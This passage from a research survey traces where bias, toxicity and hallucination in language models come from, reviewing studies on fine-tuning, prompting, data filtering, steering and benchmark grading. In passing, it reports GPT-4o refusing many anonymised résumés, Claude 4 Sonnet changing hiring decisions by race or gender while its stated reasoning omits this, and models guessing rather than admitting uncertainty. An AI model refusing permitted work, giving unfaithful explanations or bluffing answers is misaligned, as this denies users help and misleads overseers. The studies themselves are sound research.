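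The pretrained model therefore did not seem to be the main origin. Steed and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome. The links between pronouns and occupations in the unaltered pretrained model explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the later disparities. Adding each occupation's share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data raised this to 50 per cent. The same analysis of the toxicity task also pointed to the fine-tuning data, although the pretrained model's associations mattered more there.

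Balancing the fine-tuning data, the obvious repair, hardly changed the disparities. The researchers removed biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he", then fine-tuned again. The new disparities had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

They also removed every comment in the toxicity data that mentioned any of the group terms. The table shows how closely the resulting pattern of false alarms matched the original.

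| | Original fine-tuning data | All comments with group terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when both sources were removed. A pretrained model could learn from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult, and it classified the word on its own as toxic. A model without pretraining could learn much the same thing from a handful of comments in the fine-tuning data. Testing the sources one at a time therefore makes each look unimportant, although either can produce much of the harm. Removing both would make the toxicity classifier much less accurate, because its accuracy was 67 per cent without pretraining, compared with 94 per cent with it.

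Another explanation for the occupation result is that the share of "she" biographies is a proxy for how people write about men and women in each job, which is harder to measure. Deleting some of the male surgeons' biographies equalizes the numbers but doesn't change the wording of those that remain. The classifier never saw the pronouns, so it must have relied on other clues.

The regression compared occupations that differed in many ways besides their share of women. It could show that disparities were larger where the data was more lopsided, but not what evening out the data would do. The twin studies of earnings had the same limitation. Steed and colleagues conclude that developers should pay attention to the quality of the fine-tuning data and the design of the task, and should not expect simple changes to word counts to be enough.

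### A repair that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They also started with RoBERTa, but made the repair in an extra round of fine-tuning. For example, they first trained the model to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group terms. They then discarded the final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on new data with no further repair.

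The penalty measures how much the model's prediction changes when a group term is deleted from a sentence. If removing "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" makes the model much less likely to classify the sentence as hateful, the model was relying on that word and the penalty is large. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the squared changes.

The next table shows how unevenly the model raised false alarms across group terms in one of the hate-speech tests. Lower scores are fairer. In the left column, both rounds used posts from the social network Gab. In the right column, the first round used posts from a white supremacist forum and the second used Gab.

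| Repair | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| None, one round of fine-tuning | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| Extra round without a repair | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Extra round with the repair | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Repair in the final round | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The repair clearly persisted when the data came from the same source. With data from a different source, most of the improvement came from the extra training itself, and the remaining difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is small enough to be due to chance. Repairing the final classifier directly worked much better in both cases.

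Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless posts in African American English. In one test, direct repairs made this slightly worse, while the best upstream repair reduced it. The classifier correctly left alone 78.8 per cent of such posts with no repair, at most 77.5 per cent with a direct repair, and 81.2 per cent with the best upstream repair. In another test, where the model had to work out which person a pronoun referred to, the upstream repair removed some of the gender bias introduced by an extra round of training, but the model was still more biased than it would have been without that round. Attempts to repair several biases in one model gave unstable results.

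Jin and colleagues therefore recommend their method for its convenience. A developer who fine-tunes the repaired model doesn't need to collect demographic information or design a new repair, but the method "does not rival directly mitigating bias on the downstream task". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that upstream mitigation reduces the transfer of bias, but doesn't mention the exceptions.

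The two RoBERTa experiments tested different repairs, which helps explain their seemingly conflicting conclusions. Steed and colleagues removed gender from word representations without regard to the model's later task. Jin and colleagues trained the model to do a task without relying on group terms, then usually fine-tuned it on a similar one. They also found that after this repair, the early steps of further fine-tuning tended less to increase the model's reliance on those terms. Both teams made their repairs upstream of the final classifier, so knowing only that a repair is upstream is little help in predicting whether it will last.

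### Models adapted by prompting

Most people who adapt a language model today do so by writing a prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) studies how this affects bias in four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and one each from Falcon and Mistral. It uses WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence such as "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late", the model has to say who was late. Half of the sentences have no clear answer, so a model that consistently picks the nurse for "she" and the mechanic for "he" is following a stereotype.

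For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one, first when the model continued plain text and then when it answered a multiple-choice prompt. Earlier researchers had generally used different measures before and after adapting a model, which could hide a relationship between bias before and after adaptation. With the same measure for both, the correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age bias but as low as 0.42 for nationality bias.

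A high correlation means that the pattern of bias stays the same, but the bias can still shrink, so a developer who saw only the correlation could miss an improvement. In the biggest Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22 percentage points before prompting to 10 afterwards, although the correlation was still 0.94.

Asking for fairness had little effect. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), reported that the smaller Llama model's average bias was 27.8 points with a neutral prompt, 25.8 when the prompt asked it to promote gender equality, and 32.8 when the prompt asked for misogyny. Across the four models, no such instruction brought the correlation below 0.92.

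More elaborate prompts sometimes reduced bias, but no prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. One method replaces the loaded terms with neutral placeholders, gets an answer, and then asks again with the original terms. It cut the smaller Llama model's bias to 5.7 points but barely changed the pattern in the Mistral and Falcon models. Sivakumar and colleagues also put false reversals of stereotypes in the prompt, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This reduced the smaller Llama model's bias to 9.3 points, while similar neutral statements had no such effect. A version that said "all" instead of "most" left the pattern in Falcon largely intact.

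They conclude that building fairer pretrained models is the most direct solution. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they did not test it by debiasing a model and then prompting it, and they say that their correlations do not establish a cause.

### Why the method of adaptation matters

Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the new labels. After training on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, RoBERTa had learned much the same disparities whether or not it had been pretrained. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model learned earlier remains available, and the prompt can only influence how the model uses it. That would explain why debiasing the pretrained model did so little when it was then fine-tuned, and why it might do more when the model is only prompted.

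The comparison is imperfect, however, because RoBERTa is far smaller than the prompted models and learned to fill in gaps in text rather than predict what comes next. The studies also measured bias differently, and neither tested the same model with both fine-tuning and prompting. Still, the results suggest that developers who fine-tune a classifier should examine its errors and the fine-tuning data. Those who write prompts may gain more from choosing a better model, since the larger Llama model was much less biased than the smaller one under the same prompt.

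Post-training seems to resemble prompting more than classifier fine-tuning, at least in how little it rearranges existing biases. When Sivakumar and colleagues compared the Mistral and Falcon models with versions that had no instruction tuning, their patterns of bias had a correlation of at least 0.98. The average bias fell by about seven points in Mistral and by one or two in Falcon. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a related experiment on cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) that swapped the instruction data between two families of models. The models' biases still resembled those of models with the same pretraining more than those of models with the same instruction data.

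If biases from pretraining are harder to remove, knowing a bias's origin would help a developer judge how much effort a repair will take. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found some evidence for this in a different bias, the habit of repeating one answer when many are possible. A version of Olmo 3 said "Monarch" all 30 times it was asked to choose a random popular butterfly. It usually gave the same answer when the question came up in an everyday setting, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. It also preferred 42 when asked for a random number, but that preference mostly vanished in other settings.

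The preferences that best survived such rewording matched the pretrained model's top answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the least durable. Further fine-tuning meant to make answers more varied reduced the durable preferences by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. The durable ones may have fallen less partly because they were less common to begin with. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of the preferences to a particular post-training example, so most had no single example to delete.

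### Hiring tests on assistants

Recent tests of commercial assistants often find bias opposite to the stereotypes in WinoBias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and changed only the applicant's first name. The assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored applicants with women's names an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was clear in every model except Llama 3.3.

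Nobody has established why, but one proposal is that post-training overcorrects for text that historically favoured men, which would place the origin in post-training rather than in the pretraining data. Hoffstedde and colleagues found a repair without establishing the cause. Telling the assistant to disregard the applicant's name and gender made no meaningful difference, but replacing the name with a placeholder before the assistant saw the résumé removed nearly the whole effect. This repair hides group membership from the assistant, whereas the group thresholds for tabular classifiers use it to correct decisions.

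However, GPT-4o refused to assess 42 per cent of the résumés without names, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. Removing names and filtering for safety are both reasonable safeguards, but here they interfered with each other. An employer who measured only the gender gap would not have noticed the refusals.

Removing names also fails when other details reveal the same information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Several open models then favoured applicants from historically Black colleges such as Morehouse. College affiliation can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

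In simple hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks found that prompts warning against discrimination brought racial and gender gaps close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings in place, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. Across all the models and settings, racial and gender gaps of up to 12 points favoured Black and female applicants. Cutting the language about diversity from the company description did not remove the gaps.

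Reading the models' explanations did not help either. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning mentioned neither.

For open models, they tried changing the representations directly while the model was running. They first compared the average representation for prompts about Black and white people, and likewise for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. If v is a representation, u is such a direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit is

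v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the representation lies along the direction. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, the edit sets everyone's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The researchers found the directions using short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the college affiliations. It brought every gap below 2.5 points, including one in a Mistral model that had been 11 points. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models.

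The edit corrects the bias at the point where the model uses race or gender, without identifying which training text or post-training step caused it. It requires access to the model's internal representations, so an employer who rents an assistant through a company's interface can change the prompt or remove names, but only the company can make the edit.

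## Toxic language

Toxic language seems easier to trace than the unequal treatment of groups. The web contains insults, threats and slurs, and a model trained on web text learns to predict those too. Removing toxic text before training therefore looks like the obvious fix.

Researchers usually call a text toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. People disagree about which texts qualify, and nobody can read millions of model outputs, so most studies rely on a classifier. The most common is Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic.

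### Filtering the data or the output

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had language models continue each one 25 times. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48 per cent of the harmless openings. Further training on non-toxic text cut this to 23 per cent, and further training on toxic text raised it to 77 per cent. Banning a list of offensive words during decoding only reduced it to 43 per cent. A decoding method called PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal representations as it writes, reduced it to 17 per cent. However, PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per opening, and its rate might have been higher with 25.

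In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) changed the original pretraining data, which none of the repairs above did. They pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text removed. The strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents. They also tried an output filter. The model generated up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

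| Repair | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

The data filter reduced toxic output, which confirms that toxic training text is one of its origins. But the output filter reduced it more and needed no retraining. The strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as shrinking it to a third of its size.

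Human raters agreed that the repairs reduced toxicity, but after the strongest repairs they found most of the continuations that Perspective API rated as very toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the continuations that the API flagged from the most heavily filtered model. Classifiers that penalise identity terms also remove harmless text by and about the groups those terms describe. The filtered models therefore lost more accuracy on text about women than on text about men, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

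Moving the repair to another stage does not avoid this problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested further training on non-toxic text, two decoding methods and an output filter. With PPLM, one of the decoding methods, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. When people compared the models' writing, all four repairs did more damage after prompts in African American English than after prompts in White-aligned English. All four relied on the same set of labelled comments to define toxicity, so the side effect started in the labels.

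### Adding toxic text on purpose

Welbl and colleagues found that a data filter and an output filter work well together. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that cleaning the data can make some other repairs work less well.

Li and colleagues pretrained a series of Olmo models with 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25 per cent of the total. The toxic text therefore did not displace any clean text, although the models with toxic data were trained on more text overall. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

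They then tried four repairs. The first was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. The second was steering, which changes the model's internal representations while it writes. They trained small classifiers to recognise toxic text from the output of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. They picked 30 heads and pushed their output away from toxicity at three strengths. The other two were DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

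The next table compares the clean model with the one whose data was 10 per cent toxic. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of statements about demographic groups, and the RealToxicityPrompts columns use the sentence openings from 2020. Loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Repair | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
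|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

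The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before any repair, but less toxic whenever both received the same repair. The difference was small for demonstrations and large for DPO and steering. With more than 10 per cent toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the clean one.

The strong steering row exaggerates the benefit of toxic data, because strong steering damaged the general ability of the model with toxic data much more than that of the clean model. Its loss rose to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with about 14 before steering. Comparing settings with a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the model with toxic data (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) give ToxiGen scores of 8 and 20, but RealToxicityPrompts scores of 14 and 13. At that level of damage, toxic data helped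 only on ToxiGen. With weak steering, which did little damage to either model, it helped on both tests.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Strong steering cut the attack's success rate from 80 to 46 per cent for the clean model and from 82 to 38.5 per cent for the other model. They used only 200 requests, so the difference between 46 and 38.5 could be due to chance.

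These are small models with little training. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 300 times as many tokens. On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, these models got less than a third. The best share of toxic text could easily differ for a larger model or a less extreme source than 4chan. The toxicity scores also come from the classifier that Welbl and colleagues found least reliable on text from heavily detoxified models.

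### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents a concept more distinctly if it has seen the concept often. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

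An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. If toxicity overlaps with medicine by 0.8, pushing a representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for medicine, which will probably damage answers about health. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push does a quarter of that damage.

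They tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. In any arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average for the others as they became more common.

The evidence from the language models is weaker. Classifiers that detect toxicity from the attention heads were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent toxic data than in the clean one. But the model with toxic data had more heads with very high accuracy, and those are the most useful for steering. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues similarly found that a classifier trained on the representations of their most heavily filtered model was slightly worse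 at detecting toxicity than one trained on those of the unfiltered model. Neither team changed how separately the model represents toxicity while keeping everything else the same, so better separation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the better repairs.

This mechanism would also explain why the two filters of Welbl and colleagues worked so well together. Their output filter used a separate classifier, which had learned about toxicity from its own data. Steering, by contrast, relies on the model's own representations of toxicity, and prompting and preference training also work better if the model can tell toxic text from harmless text. A model trained on filtered data may never have learned to do this well.

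### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep the toxic text but mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the pretraining data, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one, and trained the model on all the marked text. To get a response, they started the output with the "good" marker, so the model continued with the kind of text that had followed that marker in training.

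The average toxicity score of the output, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering was the second most effective method, but it lowered accuracy on a reading test, which conditional training did not. Adding conditional training's markers only for the last half or last tenth of the training data worked less well than using them from the start.

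Gehman and colleagues had used similar markers when training GPT-2 further, and the rate of toxic continuations after harmless prompts fell only from 48 to 44 per cent. The effect may have been small partly because the markers were added only after pretraining. They also marked whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that marking each sentence worked much better. But Korbak and colleagues' models had only 124 million parameters, and their toxicity was still rising after ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts. Anyone who has the weights of such a model can also start its output with the "bad" marker.

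In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) avoid that last weakness by changing the training objective. Like the goldfish loss, their method leaves some tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. A classifier selects toxic tokens for this treatment, so the model learns what tends to follow an insult without learning to write one.

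They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 4 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of them from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. The resulting model recognised toxic comments better and wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. The original model, which had not seen the Reddit documents, wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Adding only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic ones.

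### Newer evidence for filtering and rewriting

Filtering has had some success in very small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a corpus in which 3.4 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping all of them significantly reduced the social bias of models trained on the rest and slightly reduced their performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the drop in bias. The ablation was well controlled, but it measured bias, not toxic output. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases.

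Rewriting unsafe text did better in *Safety Pretraining*. For example, the researchers turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training, fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Models pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8 per cent of the time, and those pretrained on only the safest text complied 43.8 per cent of the time. Adding rewritten versions of the less safe text lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. It fell to 25.1 per cent when the researchers also added examples of refusal, and to 20.0 per cent when they added moral instruction as well. It fell to about 8 per cent when they also tagged harmful passages in the pretraining data and used a decoding method that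 discards drafts likely to lead to the tag.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when these additions began. Models pretrained on safe text throughout were again the least safe before any post-training. With ordinary decoding, starting with safe text and introducing the additions after 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining worked best. With the decoding method that avoids the tag, including them from the beginning worked best, and it also separated safe and harmful text most clearly inside the model. Clear separation therefore gave the safest output only when the decoding method used it, much as toxic data helped in Li and colleagues' study only after a repair. Later starts also meant less rewritten text, so timing may not fully explain the differences.

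Two other results support rewriting toxic text, but neither shows how well it would work in pretraining. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the result. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent. GPT2-XL had already learned from unfiltered web text, so the experiment tested further training on cleaner text, although the researchers present it as a repair at the source. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that rewritten 4chan messages scored as less toxic than new conversations written by the same model, but the scores are for the text itself, not for a model trained on it.

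### What would reconcile the results

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Li and colleagues also found that filtering makes a model less toxic when nobody repairs it afterwards. Their argument for training on toxic data applies to models that are repaired later. *Safety Pretraining* measured compliance with harmful requests, so it would count a polite explanation of how to commit fraud as a failure, but not an unprovoked insult.

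Whether filtering works may also depend on the kind of failure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success filtering out hazardous biological knowledge. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts that only a few documents teach, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. This fits the condition that no other route should lead to the same failure, since a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

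Better filters might also change the results. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier that distinguishes toxic pages from pages that discuss a harmful topic, such as a history of racism. The classifier found 81 per cent of the toxic pages in its test set. A filter that removed only abuse might leave enough discussion of abuse for a model to learn the concept, although Wang and colleagues' model did not learn it from the harmless Reddit sentences.

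A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies fully carried out, would pretrain larger models on filtered, raw, labelled and rewritten versions of the same corpus. It would then apply the same repairs to each model, compare the models at equal loss, and have people judge the output.

Until someone does, the choice depends largely on whether the later repair will be in place. By Li and colleagues' figures, the model trained with 10 per cent toxic data is less toxic on average than the clean one if weak steering runs on more than about 29 per cent of uses, as measured by ToxiGen, or about 76 per cent, as measured by RealToxicityPrompts. A developer who releases the weights cannot guarantee that steering will run that often, so they have a stronger reason to filter the data or to use a repair that changes the weights, such as DPO.

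## Hallucination

A model can learn to write falsehoods without training on false text, unlike insults, which it learns from text that contains them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

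Several things had to go wrong together. The training data probably mentioned this birthday rarely or never. Pretraining had taught the model to continue a text with something likely, and a date usually follows a question about a birthday. Post-training had not taught it to decline, and nothing in the product caught the mistake before the answer was shown. A change at any of these points could have prevented the error. The fault in the data is an unusual kind of origin because something is missing, so developers have nothing to remove. They have to add the missing fact or stop the model from guessing.

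### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Suppose a model trained on many obituaries has to continue one about someone who wasn't in its training data. A date nearly always follows "was born on", so the best prediction spreads the probability over every day of the year. Sampling from that prediction gives a precise date that is wrong about 364 times in 365. "I don't know" would be more honest, but obituaries hardly ever contain it, so predicting it would increase the model's loss.

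Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and concluded that the cause has nothing to do with the quality of the data. The 2025 paper extends the argument to models that answer prompts and can decline. It does this by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them. Take a collection in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible falsehoods. Use the model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

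error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of real text they make up. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because while a gap remains, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

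A model rarely misspells words because it can learn the patterns that separate correct spellings from misspellings. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so for people missing from the data, the model distinguishes them only about as well as chance. The formula then implies that nearly every birthday the model writes for these people is false.

The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a bound for facts of this kind:

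error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact occurs exactly once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the error rate with a billion examples is at least about 19 per cent. With a million examples, the lower bound is only about 8 per cent because the third term is larger.

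Facts that occur once matter because they indicate how much is missing from the data. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of a sample is things that occur once, about a fifth of new draws will be things that weren't in the sample. The predicted errors therefore fall on facts that are absent from the data, and a model could still be right about every fact that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to about s, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

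The proof assumes that every training statement is true and that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the other answers, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound, since real data contains errors and people can phrase a fact in many ways. Copying every obituary would reduce s to zero without giving the model information about anyone new, but the theorem would no longer apply because the examples would not be independent.

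The bound is also weak unless the model is well calibrated, so developers can avoid it by giving up calibration. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only in pretrained models, before post-training.

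In a talk, Vempala called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical". According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. Invented references are harder to explain, because web pages and reference lists usually mention a published article several times. Few articles should therefore count as one-off facts, yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be right, but it is a separate explanation, which the bound does not predict.

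Other false statements have causes besides missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, probably because it receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models also copy mistakes from their training text, and Tülu 3 invented software output because its mathematics training examples relied on that software.

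### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to decline to answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training them this way. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may score "I don't know" below a response that contains factual errors.

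Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 points on average, which is better than declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so declining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, a guess at confidence p averages p − (1 − p)L points, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only above a confidence threshold t therefore sets L at t/(1 − t), which is 3 for a threshold of 0.75.

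| Confidence | Value of a guess, right-or-wrong grading | Value of a guess, wrong answers cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 20% | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Declining instead | 0 | 0 |

Ranking models by accuracy can favour a model that guesses over one that declines to answer, as two small OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined 63.2 per cent. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first. When the prompt included a rule that declining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test because it declined some questions it could have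 answered correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer. They want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because existing hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

### Cleaner data and unfamiliar facts

Correcting false documents helps when a model would have copied the mistake, but it cannot supply a birthday that no document contains. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text doesn't solve the problem either, because the bound holds even when the data contains many of them.

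Fine-tuning on true text can make hallucination worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on information that was new to it. The model at first hallucinated less, then more. A plausible explanation is that it eventually learned to give answers that its earlier training didn't support, and began to do the same on other questions. If so, a developer could stop the fine-tuning earlier or leave out the unfamiliar facts. Checking the fine-tuning data for errors would not reveal the problem, because whether an example did harm would depend on what the model had already learned.

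### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changes the training objective. The standard reward for a short factual question is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The new reward is also 1 when the model explicitly admits uncertainty, so only a wrong answer earns 0. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, rarely declined a question. Afterwards it declined 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5 per cent of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It would otherwise have got most of the declined questions wrong.

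This reward is too generous by the calculation above, because a model that earns as much for declining as for a correct answer should decline whenever it is less than certain. The training counteracts this by adding a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the original model's. With a moderate penalty, accuracy stayed at its original level. How often the model declines therefore depends on both the reward and the strength of the penalty, which a developer has to set by experiment.

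A model could instead answer every question and state its confidence, leaving the user to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Developers could not judge such a model by calibration alone because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. They add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, in which case withholding the answer may be better.

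### Comparing several answers

Developers can also look for signs of guessing without retraining the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays because its prediction was spread over many dates. A model that had learned the date would probably have given the same one each time. Farquhar and colleagues used this difference in a 2024 paper in *Nature* on semantic entropy. The method draws several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

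entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

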